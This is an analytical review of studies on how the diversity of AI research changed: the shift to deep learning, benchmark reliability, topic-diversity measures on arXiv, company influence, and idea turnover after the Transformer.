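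Koch and Peterson studied how the field responded by searching 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for words associated with five approaches. They estimated how quickly new papers on each approach appeared. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

The timing suggests that researchers were responding to a public result. The older approaches didn't die out. The number of papers on them held steady, but the field was growing fast, so their share shrank and balance fell sharply. Koch and Peterson write that deep learning grew at the expense of other lines of research, but their data also fit a milder description, in which deep learning took nearly all of the field's growth.

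They argue that deep learning won because it could exploit large datasets and graphics chips better than its rivals could, not because of a great intellectual advance. In Hooker's hardware lottery, such a fit between a method and the available hardware is luck, but on Sutton's argument, the ability to exploit cheap computation is what makes a method good.

A convincing win in 2012 explains why researchers moved to deep learning, but the interviews suggest that they stayed partly out of caution. A principal scientist at Apple called adding data and computation "the path of least resistance", because it guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can schedule a breakthrough. The AI researcher François Chollet said that the cost of training runs had risen from $1 million to $100 million and that the resulting systems were perhaps twice as good. He expected people to explore new directions only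 when the current approach stalled.

### What the monoculture delivered

Koch and Peterson conclude that concentrating on deep learning brought very rapid progress, including systems that detect tumours in medical images better than experts do. They think this concentration is also moving AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised AlphaFold, a deep learning system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues note that by mid-2026, AI systems had largely reached the ceiling of the leading benchmarks.

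These results weaken the claim that the field committed itself to a method that would soon stop improving. But a test on which the best systems all score near the maximum can't show how much more the method will improve.

Koch and Peterson also conclude that the field gave up a good deal to move so fast. Larger networks need more electricity and data, and companies have gathered some of that data in ways that compromised people's privacy. The systems also reproduce social prejudices that are hard to remove from such large datasets.

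The field also lost some of its ability to explain its methods. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at a leading AI conference in 2017, compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners couldn't say why their methods worked. LeCun replied that staying with weaker methods because a theory explains them is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. Deep learning has outperformed the better-understood methods, but Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still describes modern AI as extraordinarily capable and short of scientific foundations.

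Koch and Peterson consider AlphaFold's task of predicting protein structures solved, but they say biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the goal was to predict a protein's shape or to explain how it forms. Koch and Peterson don't think anyone can answer whether a monoculture is better or worse overall than freer research.

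*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, calls the relationship between benchmarks and deep learning a "symbiosis". It argues that benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and that people have little except benchmarks to judge these networks by, because they can't easily see how the networks work.

### What benchmarks can rank

If researchers adopted deep learning because it scored well on benchmarks, the case that it earned its place depends on how reliable those benchmarks were. Statisticians advise researchers to restrict access to test data, since people who check their scores repeatedly will fit their programs to the quirks of the test, but AI researchers put their test data on the internet. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) asks why benchmarks worked anyway.

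Moritz Hardt summarises the evidence in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research and favour large companies, but defends them on the grounds that rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores don't. Popular image-recognition systems rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

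This is good evidence that benchmarks identified real improvements within deep learning, but weaker evidence that they were a fair test of deep learning against other approaches. ImageNot is the same size as ImageNet, and Koch and Peterson think that size gave deep learning its advantage. A test with a few hundred examples might have ranked deep learning and its alternatives differently.

Hardt also thinks that language models have damaged the old system. Nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, so a worse model may win because its training data included similar questions. Training every model on the same task-relevant data before the test can correct for this. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can also change which strong model ranks first.

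Other work casts further doubt on recent scores. Companies now announce results mostly in press releases and blog posts, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) finds that they use the benchmarks they highlight more to tell a story than as standard measurements. A review by 42 researchers, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), found that many tests of language models fall short of scientific standards. The 2012 result still stands, since the contestants were tested on the same images, but a high score in 2026 is weaker evidence of whether the field is on the best path.

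### What a single selection rule leaves out

Even a sound benchmark can compare only the work that researchers submit to it. Lotfi and colleagues quote Recht, who describes machine learning as a huge search that fixates on goals "where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the others. Researchers improve what they can score, so questions without a score get little attention.

One of their examples is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The inventors did not claim that their method beat existing ones, and one reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough for the conference. It became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. But the conference accepted it, so the example also shows that reviewers can look past benchmark scores.

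Lotfi and colleagues' history of attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, is more persuasive. Attention came from the machine translation community, which overlapped with linguistics and had its own venues and standards for decades. Designs descended from that work later helped AlphaFold predict protein structures. Translation researchers used benchmarks too, so the history shows the value of having several communities with different tests more than it shows that benchmarks stifle ideas. Lotfi and colleagues therefore suggest that conferences run different scoring systems side by side, such as one for novelty and one for performance, and accept the best papers from each.

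### Variety that came from weak computers

Some of the lost variety may not have been worth keeping. Koch and Peterson write that the methods of the 1990s and 2000s were all reasonably competitive because data and computing power were scarce. Researchers chose among them partly by fashion, and many presumably kept using whatever they had learned as students.

Suppose five methods score between 70 and 72 on a small dataset, and researchers divide evenly among them. When a dataset a hundred times larger becomes available, one method scores 90 on it and the rest score 75. Most researchers switch to the best method, so the effective number of methods falls from five to just over one. The field has lost nothing by narrowing in this way, because researchers switched after learning which method was best.

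In 2012 deep learning beat methods that researchers had worked on seriously for years, but that comparison is now out of date. Since then deep learning has received nearly all of the growth in attention, and nobody has spent a comparable amount on a rival, so its lead now reflects investment as well as merit. Its successes show that it was a good choice, but they can't show that it was better than alternatives nobody funded.

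Kuhn wrote that scientific revolutions have losses as well as gains, and that scientists are "peculiarly blind" to the losses because the winners write the textbooks and train the next generation. Progress will look obvious to people who share a paradigm, no matter what they have given up.

### Whether cheap research labour would widen the search

If researchers neglect alternatives because exploring them is expensive and uncertain, automated researchers might make them cheap enough to try. Koch and Peterson don't discuss this possibility. It is an inference from their account, particularly from what Chollet and the Apple scientist said about why companies prefer scaling.

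In the earlier invented example, a project on the alternative was worth 3 to the researcher. A laboratory might have many such alternatives, and a dominant line on which the first project is worth 10, the next 9, the next 8 and so on. If each project takes human labour worth 5, the laboratory runs the five best projects on the dominant line and no alternatives. If automation cuts that to 1, the laboratory runs nine projects on the dominant line and every alternative.

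The inference depends on two conditions. The first is that returns on the dominant line diminish, as Chollet believes. If every further project on it were still worth 10, cheap labour would produce more of them.

The second is that the laboratory is limited by labour. Automated researchers still need computing power, both to run themselves and to test their ideas. If the laboratory has enough computing power for only seven projects, it will choose the seven on the dominant line that are worth 4 or more, however cheap labour becomes. Alternatives that need little computation would have the best chance, unless they had to match deep learning on a benchmark that rewards scale.

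## Topic diversity in AI papers up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues found that, by most of their measures, the diversity of topics in AI papers rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. It fell only in some versions of the analysis. They released the study in 2020 and revised it in 2022, and they believed it was the first to measure topic diversity across a large body of AI papers. Most of the measures don't show the narrowing that people agree happened, whether they think AI research locked in too early or converged for good reasons.

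### Finding the AI papers and their topics

Klinger and colleagues downloaded all of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. The collection held 1.84 million papers from April 1986 to August 2020. arXiv covers AI well, since most papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, also appear there.

Authors choose subject categories for their papers when they upload them. Four of the categories are plainly about AI, and together they held just under 89,000 papers. But someone who uses a neural network to study materials may choose only a physics category, so the researchers also searched the rest of the site. They found the 20 terms most characteristic of each AI category, added others that appear in similar contexts, and counted how often papers elsewhere used them. A paper counted as AI if its total was above

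$$k = \frac{(\bar{t}_{\text{out}} + F s_{\text{out}}) + \bar{t}_{\text{in}}}{2}$$

Here $\bar{t}_{\text{in}}$ is the average count for papers inside the category, $\bar{t}_{\text{out}}$ is the average outside it, and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the standard deviation outside it. The researchers set the factor $F$ by hand. The threshold is halfway between the count for a typical AI paper and the count for an outside paper with unusually many AI terms. For the artificial intelligence category, the averages were 1.4 and 0.1, and $F$ was 2. If the standard deviation were 0.3 (an invented figure), the threshold would be 1.05, and a paper would need at least two of the terms.

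Some of the terms, such as "agent" and "belief", are also common outside AI, so the search picked up economics papers when $F$ was lower. The final collection had about 110,000 AI papers. The term lists lean towards deep learning, so the search probably found medical papers that use neural networks more easily than medical papers that use logical rules.

The researchers then fitted Gerlach and colleagues' network-based topic model to the abstracts and got 750 topics. They dropped 193 of these, mostly stock academic phrases that appeared in more than 10% of papers, and kept 557. Dropping very common topics could also remove a real subject that had become very popular, which would make the field look less concentrated than it was.

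### A rise after 2012 and a halt from 2017

The study has nine series of results, because Klinger and colleagues calculated three kinds of measure in three ways each:

- For balance, they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of topic shares, the same index with each paper assigned to its strongest topic, and Shannon entropy.
- For Weitzman diversity, they used three definitions of the distance between topics.
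- For Rao-Stirling diversity, they used two definitions of distance, plus a version with each paper assigned to its strongest topic.

The balance and Rao-Stirling series both rise steeply after 2012 and are roughly flat from 2017. The Weitzman series are smoother, and grow and level off earlier. In one setting, Weitzman diversity rises again in the last few years and then drops in 2020. The researchers think this drop may be because data collection stops in August of that year, so fewer topics had time to appear.

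The difference makes sense, because Weitzman diversity ignores how much work each topic gets. AI research doesn't seem to have lost many topics by 2020, but attention stopped spreading across them.

The chart of these results shows when diversity rose or fell, but not by how much. To fit nine series on a common scale, the researchers converted each to z-scores by subtracting the series' average and dividing by its standard deviation. A field that gained a lot of diversity and one that gained very little could produce the same curve, so the chart makes it hard to tell whether a dip after 2017 is large enough to matter.

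The early part of the curve is also based on few papers. Of the AI papers in the collection, 94% appeared after 2012, leaving fewer than 7,000 from earlier years. In the first half of 2020, one in five papers uploaded to the site was about AI, and 60% of the AI papers in the collection appeared after 2018. More papers would normally cover more topics, so this growth makes it more striking that diversity stayed roughly level.

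The OECD essay on the study goes further, describing growth in diversity that "stagnated and even started to decline from the mid-2010s". The study supports "stagnated" much better than "decline".

### How a takeover can raise diversity at first

Diversity rose even as deep learning was taking over. Klinger and colleagues suggest this happened because deep learning was new and people were trying it out in many settings. But a takeover would also raise measured diversity for a while simply because of how diversity is calculated.

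The growth of one approach can first raise a field's diversity, as measured by entropy, and then lower it. Suppose statistical and symbolic methods each have 45% of a field and deep learning has 10%. The entropy is 1.37 bits. If deep learning grows until each approach has a third, the entropy rises to 1.58 bits, the maximum for three approaches. If deep learning then reaches 70% and the others fall to 15% each, the entropy drops to 1.18 bits.

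Earlier work from the same group fits the first half of this pattern. *A Semantic Analysis of the Recent Evolution of AI Research*, published by the British innovation foundation Nesta, found that the share of deep learning papers had grown fourfold since 2012 while the share using statistical methods had halved. It also compared the mix of topics in neighbouring years. The mix changed gradually before 2010, abruptly between 2010 and 2014, and less from year to year after that.

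The flat stretch from 2017 to 2020 could therefore be a peak before a decline in diversity, or it could equally mean that the field had settled into a stable mix of topics. Three and a half years of data aren't enough to tell which.

### Changing the papers and the topic model

The researchers had made several judgement calls, so they repeated the analysis in three other ways. In each, they fitted a topic model twenty times, with a number of topics drawn at random between 200 and 400, and recalculated all nine series.

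They first changed the definition of an AI paper. They took a random sample of 10,000 papers from their collection and looked up the other papers on the site that cited the sampled papers or were cited by them. Most of these linked papers were already in the collection. The missing ones that cited AI work were often about translation, object detection or image generation, so the original search had overlooked some applications of deep learning. They then repeated the analysis, adding the missing papers that had more than one citation link to the sample.

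They then repeated the analysis with Latent Dirichlet Allocation on a sample of 50,000 papers.

The last test is the most useful because it used 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020, which deals with two problems that would make later years look more diverse. Those years have more papers, and a topic model trained mostly on recent papers may divide recent subjects finely and lump older ones together.

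In all three tests, diversity rose in the mid-2010s and then levelled off, and in some series it declined. The Weitzman series again differed, especially with Latent Dirichlet Allocation. The levelling off is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the topic model or of the field's rapid growth. But every test used papers from the same website. If computer vision researchers started posting there later than statisticians did, for example, the mix of topics would have changed even if nobody's research had.

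Klinger and colleagues also found signs that topics had moved closer together. They drew one network for 2013 to 2016 and another for 2019 and 2020, linking two topics whenever they appeared in the same paper. The average distance between topics fell from 5.8 steps in the earlier network to 5.2 in the later one, and fewer groups of topics were cut off from the rest. Symbolic and statistical topics dominated the earlier network, while vision, language and security were more prominent in the later one. The shorter distances could help explain why Rao-Stirling diversity stopped growing, since that measure falls when topics get closer. However, the later network includes many more papers, which create more links, so some of the change may come from growth alone.

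### Papers with and without company authors

To compare companies with everyone else, the researchers needed to know where authors worked. They looked up each paper's title in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications, and matched the institutions listed there to a register that records whether each one is a company, a university or something else. They corrected some of the results by hand because the database listed DeepMind as part of Google and the register had no entry for OpenAI.

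Companies accounted for about 10% of all institutional participation in AI papers, roughly ten times their share in the rest of the collection. The 15 most active companies, led by Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and Facebook, took part in almost 60% of AI papers in the mid-2000s, when very few such papers were published. They took part in around 25% between 2015 and 2019, and nearly 20% in early 2020. Their share fell even though their output didn't, because everyone else's output grew faster.

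The researchers then drew 1,000 papers that involved a company and 1,000 that did not, all published after 2015. They did this 30 times for each measure and setting. The company papers were less diverse on average in all nine comparisons.

Companies and universities also worked on different topics. Companies published relatively more on recommendation systems, advertising, running neural networks on graphics chips, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a network. They were also more likely to mention code and the code-sharing site GitHub, which Klinger and colleagues think may encourage others to adopt the companies' techniques. Universities published relatively more on MRI scans, healthcare, epidemics, and the legal and ethical side of AI.

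Equal sample sizes make this a fair comparison of the two bodies of work, but it doesn't show that a typical company's research is narrower than a typical university's. A thousand company papers come largely from a few big firms in similar businesses, while a thousand other papers come from hundreds of institutions. The company papers could therefore be less diverse as a group even if each firm covered as many topics as a university of the same size.

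### Comparing individual organisations

Klinger and colleagues tried to answer this question with a regression on the 188 organisations that had at least 75 AI papers. They used the years 2018, 2019 and 2020, which gave 564 observations:

$$d = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{company} + \beta_2 \log(\text{papers}) + \beta_3\,\text{year} + \varepsilon$$

The outcome $d$ is an organisation's diversity in one year. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the difference in diversity between companies and other organisations, after controlling for how much each organisation published and the year. A second version adds a constant for each organisation to account for characteristics that don't change over time.

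The study's results table marks some coefficients with a star, for significance at the 10% level, when they are far from significant, so the t-values are a better guide. A t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if its t-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Series | Company | Company, with organisation constants | Year | Year, with organisation constants |
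|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, setting 1 | −0.99 | −0.80 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Balance, setting 2 | −1.79 | −1.33 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Balance, setting 3 | −1.67 | **−2.25** | 1.49 | **2.00** |
| Weitzman, setting 1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | −0.57 | 0.89 |
| Weitzman, setting 2 | −0.15 | 0.43 | −0.60 | 0.74 |
| Weitzman, setting 3 | **−4.41** | **−2.84** | 0.96 | **2.27** |
| Rao-Stirling, setting 1 | −1.28 | −0.69 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
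| Rao-Stirling, setting 2 | −0.32 | −0.28 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| Rao-Stirling, setting 3 | **−3.66** | **−2.22** | 1.02 | 0.62 |

Five of the 18 company estimates (in bold) pass the threshold, and all five are negative. They come from only three of the nine series.

Even this probably overstates the evidence. Google is a company in all three years, so a constant for Google already includes any effect of being a company, and the data can't separate the two. The estimates in the second column therefore deserve little weight. In the first column, eight of the nine estimates are negative and two are significant. This is some evidence that companies are narrower than universities with the same output, but much weaker evidence than the comparison of pooled papers.

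The clearest result of the regression is that organisations that published more had greater topic diversity. This held in every version, with t-values of at least 6.7.

### Broader organisations in a field that stood still

The last two columns of the table show whether organisations' research topics became more or less diverse over time. Fifteen of the 18 estimates are positive, so the typical organisation may have covered slightly more topics each year, while topic diversity in the field as a whole did not change.

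These two trends are compatible if organisations were becoming more alike, as in the earlier example of four laboratories that all moved into language models. Another possibility, mentioned by Klinger and colleagues, is that narrow organisations came to make up a larger share of the field.

The evidence for a rise within organisations is weak. Only two of the 18 estimates pass the threshold, and about one would pass by chance if nothing had changed. They also cover only three years, the last of which is incomplete. A more direct test would measure whether the overlap in topics between organisations grew.

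The researchers also used the model to identify organisations that were narrower than expected. They included Google and Microsoft, but also the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers advise caution because the margins of error for most organisations are very wide.

The ranking may also make the biggest publishers look narrower than they are. The model assumes that diversity keeps rising steadily with the logarithm of the number of papers, but with 557 topics, entropy can't go above about 9.1 bits. The biggest publishers may be close enough to this limit that extra papers add little diversity, and they would then fall below the model's prediction even though they cover a wide range of topics. Some of the biggest publishers are indeed at the bottom of the ranking, as we would expect if this were happening.

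### Citations and collaborators

The companies' share of AI papers had not grown much in recent years, so they could hardly have stopped the field from diversifying just by publishing more. Klinger and colleagues therefore looked at whether companies had influenced what other researchers worked on.

Papers that involved a company averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for the rest. These averages can mislead because a few papers get thousands of citations and most get almost none. The median was 1 citation for papers that involved a company and 0 for the rest.

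Company papers might also get more citations simply because they are about popular subjects. The researchers tested this with a Poisson regression, which suits counts, and controlled for each paper's year, number of institutions and mix of topics. With the most detailed description of topics, the coefficient for company involvement was 0.76. This is the logarithm of a ratio, so company papers received about $e^{0.76} \approx 2.1$ times as many citations as similar papers without a company. When the researchers left topics out, the ratio was about 2.5, so popular subjects explain less than half of the gap.

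*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a later study of about 49,800 conference papers, found a similar advantage for papers funded by large technology companies.

Citations are an imperfect sign of influence over a field's direction. Company papers may get more citations because companies have more computing power, better-known authors or better publicity. Other researchers may cite a company's model because they have to compare their own method with it, not because it changed their research plans.

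Companies could also influence the field through joint work with universities. About 60% of papers that involved a company also had a university author. The companies' most frequent partners were the elite American universities whose research had looked narrow in the regression. The ten universities that worked with companies most averaged 23.4 citations per AI paper, compared with 10.3 for those ranked below 500th.

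Part of the citation gap arises because a university's total includes its joint papers with companies, and those papers get more citations anyway. Klinger and colleagues speculate that collaboration spreads deep learning by giving academics access to data, skills and computing power. Their data would look much the same if companies had chosen to work with famous departments that already did deep learning.

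### What the researchers say they could not show

Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not claim that companies caused diversity to level off. To investigate causes, they suggest checking whether researchers change topics after moving from universities to companies, and whether organisations do so after they start collaborating with companies.

They also point out that companies keep some research private. They expect this work to be more applied than what companies publish, so the published papers probably make company research look narrower than it is. The matching process missed some smaller and less well-known institutions, which may have made academic research look less diverse than it is. These biases affect the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

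Most of the measures are also limited because they depend on a topic's share of the field. The field was growing so fast that these measures may understate how many ideas people were exploring. Koch and Peterson's counts suggest this, since the number of papers on older approaches held steady.

The researchers concede that some of the lost diversity may have had little value, since academics sometimes keep using old methods out of habit or because they lack the equipment for newer ones. They would like to know the minimum activity needed to keep a line of research alive. That number would be more useful than any of the nine series to anyone who wants to preserve alternatives to deep learning, because they could use it to judge whether a topic with a shrinking share was in danger of disappearing.

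### Evidence from sixty years of citations

A separate group reached related conclusions from citations. In *evolution of AI*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) analyze sixty years of publications to see how AI papers cite one another and how AI exchanges ideas with other fields. Frank, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, reports that scientific impact within AI was becoming less diverse and that companies were overtaking universities as the hubs of the field.

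This is a useful check on the company findings because a different team reached a similar result a year earlier without relying on topic models. It is a weaker check on the finding that topic diversity stalled, because impact can become concentrated while topics remain varied. For instance, researchers in medicine, robotics and translation could all cite the same few papers from Google. Conversely, a hundred laboratories could work on one problem, with citations spread evenly among them.

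Frank and colleagues also found that AI researchers had come to draw less on psychology and cognitive science, a change that a count of topics within AI could easily miss. They report that social scientists were not keeping up with the volume of AI research and were less likely to cite AI papers written in industry. If companies were becoming the centre of the field, the researchers best placed to study AI's effects on society were paying less attention to the field's most important work.

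## Topic diversity since the Transformer

Klinger and colleagues' data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Lu and colleagues cover computer science more broadly, up to 2025, using 7.18 million English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. They find that research attention narrowed sharply after 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and they argue that each AI breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would have come from.

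This argument rests on the view that inventions mostly recombine existing ideas. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its people gradually lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing. In formal models, this loss happened because there were few people to learn from. Lu and colleagues think even a huge, well-connected community can suffer a similar loss if almost everyone in it works on the same approach.

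However, their main figures cover all of computer science, so they could mean that AI research has narrowed, or that AI has grown faster than the rest of computer science while staying as varied as before.

### Attention across computer science

The Gini coefficient of keywords stayed at about 0.26 from 1990 to 2017, through the rise of the Web and the years after AlexNet. By 2025 it had risen to 0.33. The Gini coefficient of citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 and then fell slightly. OpenAlex's citation records are incomplete before 2012, so the flat period before the rise in citation concentration covers only about five years.

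The keyword figure has clearly risen, but 0.33 is not extreme. A Gini coefficient is at least as large as the gap between a group's share of the mentions and its share of the keywords. The most popular 1% of keywords can therefore have at most 27% of all mentions at a coefficient of 0.26, and at most 34% at 0.33.

Part of the rise could come from the growing number of papers. Suppose ten common words always get 80% of keyword mentions, and a thousand rare words share the other 20%. In a year with 100 mentions, each common word gets 8, and about 20 of the rare words get one each. The other rare words don't appear, so they don't enter the calculation, and the Gini coefficient is 0.47. In a year with 10,000 mentions, each common word gets 800 and each rare word gets about 2. The coefficient rises to 0.79, although researchers' interests haven't changed.

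Lu and colleagues repeated their calculation with five and with fifteen keywords per abstract and still found the break in 2017. They did not check whether it remains when the number of papers per year is held fixed. But computer science also grew for decades before 2017 while the coefficient stayed flat, so growth alone is unlikely to explain a sudden rise.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared equal numbers of random pairs of papers from each year and found that computer science preprints have grown more alike at a nearly constant rate since 2015, slowing slightly in recent years. This supports the claim that computer science has narrowed, but not that something changed abruptly in 2017.

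### Nouns as a stand-in for ideas

To look for exhaustion, Lu and colleagues treat every noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea that can be born, die and come back. A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is born when it first becomes stable and dies after three years in a row without being stable.

Suppose at least ten papers a year use the noun "hypercube" from 1991 to 1999, and fewer than ten do afterwards. The noun is born in 1991. Its last stable year is 1998, because 1999 would count only if at least ten papers also used it in 2000. It dies in 2001 and would revive if it became stable again. The stock of active ideas is the number of nouns that have ever been stable, minus those currently dead.

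The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and then declined each time. More nouns also died after each breakthrough, sometimes with a delay. The stock of active nouns rose along an S-shaped curve and then fell below it. To describe this, the researchers borrowed a model from ecology, in which a population grows until it reaches the most that its environment can support:

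$$L(t) = n_0 + \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $n_0$ is the starting level, $K$ is the amount of growth still possible, $r$ is the speed of growth and $t_0$ is the year when growth is fastest. The ceiling is $n_0 + K$. From year $t_d$, the model multiplies the curve by $e^{-r_d(t - t_d)}$, which makes it decline at rate $r_d$. If $r_d$ were 0.05, for example, the stock would be about 14% below the curve after three years.

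They fitted the model separately to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the shortfall below it was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. The stock seems to have started to bend downwards again during the growth in large language models, before reaching a new ceiling. The researchers say they need more years of data to be sure of this last decline.

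Nouns are a rough guide to ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary English nouns long before 2017, so an idea as important as the Transformer might not count as a birth, whereas the name of a new chatbot would. Many new ideas also have names that combine old words, such as "diffusion model". The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with whole phrases and found the same cycles. But their phrases include articles and adjectives, so "a diffusion model" and "the diffusion model" might count as separate ideas. A noun can also die because people rename the idea.

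The ceilings are harder to trust than the cycles. The model has six adjustable numbers, and there are only six yearly counts from 2012 to 2017, so a good fit over those years is weak evidence that a ceiling exists. The threshold of ten papers is also easier to reach in a bigger field, which alone could raise the apparent ceiling. The declines are more informative because growth in the number of papers should have increased the number of active nouns.

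The timing of the declines is less certain. A noun last stable in 2017 is counted as dying in 2020, so some losses that appear after the Transformer began before it. The data may also miss some nouns that were stable in 2024. A noun is stable that year only if ten papers from 2025 use it, and the database probably lacked some of that year's papers when the researchers downloaded their data in December 2025. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of why computer science has so many more papers, ends one comparison in 2023 because a similar database was still adding recent publications.

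The cycles aren't unique to AI. Lu and colleagues applied the same method to structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules such as proteins. New nouns surged and then declined as cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging molecules at very low temperatures, came into wide use. They surged again after AlphaFold, though less strongly. But AlphaFold greatly increased the stock of active nouns. The researchers attribute this increase to AlphaFold reviving nearly abandoned work on protein structures that nobody had been able to solve. A dominant method can therefore revive old topics as well as crowd them out.

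Comparing AI with the rest of computer science also complicates the argument. After each breakthrough, AI gained more new nouns and lost fewer than the other fields. The rate of new nouns in those fields fell below its pre-2012 level. If nouns do track ideas, the fields outside AI show the clearest sign of running out of them.

### A growing field or a narrowing one

AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. This growth reduces the diversity of computer science even if nothing changes within any field.

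Suppose computer science consists of AI, systems and theory, with shares of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Later the shares are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. (Only the AI shares are close to the real ones.) The entropy across the three fields falls from 1.52 to 1.37 bits. The entropy of all topics in computer science is the sum of two parts:

$$H_{\text{total}} = H_{\text{between}} + \sum_f w_f H_f$$

The first part is the entropy across fields, and the second is the average entropy within fields, weighted by each field's share $w_f$. If every field has 16 equally common topics, each has an internal entropy of 4 bits before and after. The total then falls from 5.52 to 5.37 bits, equivalent to going from 46 equally common topics to 41, even though AI researchers are working on the same mix of topics as before.

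The same fall could come entirely from narrowing within AI. If the fields keep their original shares but AI goes from 16 effective topics to about 12, the total also drops to 5.37 bits. A single figure for computer science can't distinguish these cases, and Lu and colleagues don't report a separate keyword Gini coefficient for AI.

Eight AI-related categories accounted for 70.5% of the increase in computer science preprints on arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, according to Li and colleagues, who divided each preprint equally among its categories. Machine learning and computer vision alone accounted for nearly two-fifths of the increase.

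### Researchers who move into AI

Lu and colleagues also tracked 3.7 million authors. For each year, they labelled each author as working in AI, systems or theory, depending on which field had the most of that author's papers, and counted a move whenever the label changed. Of the 918,862 moves, 53.81% were into AI.

That figure may look unremarkable for a field that produces about half of all papers, but people already in AI can't move into it. Suppose researchers leave every field at the same rate and choose between the other two in proportion to their size. With shares of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, two-thirds of those leaving systems and half of those leaving theory would choose AI, so the share of all moves ending in AI would be

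$$0.40 \times \frac{0.40}{0.60} + 0.20 \times \frac{0.40}{0.80} \approx 0.37$$

The later shares of 55%, 33% and 12% give 35%, because fewer people are left outside AI to move into it. The observed 54% is far above both figures.

Every move goes into AI, out of it, or between systems and theory, so AI gained people overall if more than half of the moves went into it. Even if all the other moves were out of AI, there would still be about 70,000 more moves in than out.

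But the AI label also covers fuzzy logic, image encryption, QR codes and currency recognition, so an author who moves into AI isn't necessarily moving to deep learning or language models. An author who publishes one paper a year may also change labels without changing interests much.

The probability of moving peaks 31.8 years after an author's first publication, or at about age 57 for someone who first published at 25, although the researchers describe the typical mover as mid-career. The statistical model explains little of the variation in who moves, so the peak is a poor predictor of any individual's behaviour.

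Researchers changing fields explain only part of AI's growth. Li and colleagues found that two-thirds of the authors who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025 had first done so after 2021. Many weren't new to research, since about three-quarters of those who first posted there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Still, with so many newcomers, AI's share could rise quickly even if nobody already in computer science changed fields.

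### Language models at five AI conferences

Studies of AI papers alone avoid the problem of AI's growing share. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at five leading conferences: ACL (language), CVPR (vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning). Together, the conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, so counts are easier to interpret as shares of each year's total.

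| Keyword | Earlier count | Share of that year's papers | Count in 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Under 340 (2022) | Under 4% | 3,720 | 18.8% |
| Diffusion models | 128 (2022) | 1.5% | 2,101 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 5.6% | 1,202 | 6.1% |

Diffusion models generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Together with language models, they grew from small topics to almost 30% of papers in three years. The number of reinforcement learning papers grew almost ninefold in eight years, but their share barely increased because the conferences grew nearly as fast. The number of diffusion model papers rose by about 400 between 2024 and 2025, while their share fell from 11.8% to 10.6%.

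At least 70% of the 2025 papers had neither of the two fast-growing keywords. This figure probably overstates how varied the field was, because the keywords come from titles and authors' keyword lists. Someone who used a language model to study medical records might not mention the model in either.

Language research gives the clearest evidence of concentration. Machine translation was once the leading topic at the ACL conference, and the keyword "neural machine translation" peaked in 2019 at 64 papers, or 4.4% of the total. In 2025, "large language models" applied to 447 papers, or 9.8%, more than twice that share. Older problems, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to or which meaning of a word a writer intended, had the same number of papers as before or fewer, even though the conference had grown enormously.

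Khanbayov and Kurban describe this as consolidation but don't calculate an overall measure of diversity. They also point out that NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, still publishes many papers on established subjects such as optimization, even though those subjects have lost share.

New topics have appeared as well. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers with the keyword "reasoning" rose from 47 to 216, and the number on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering, rose from 22 to 97. How much diversity this restores depends on the measure. Entropy would count these topics as fully separate from language models, but they would add little to Rao-Stirling diversity because they are all so closely related.

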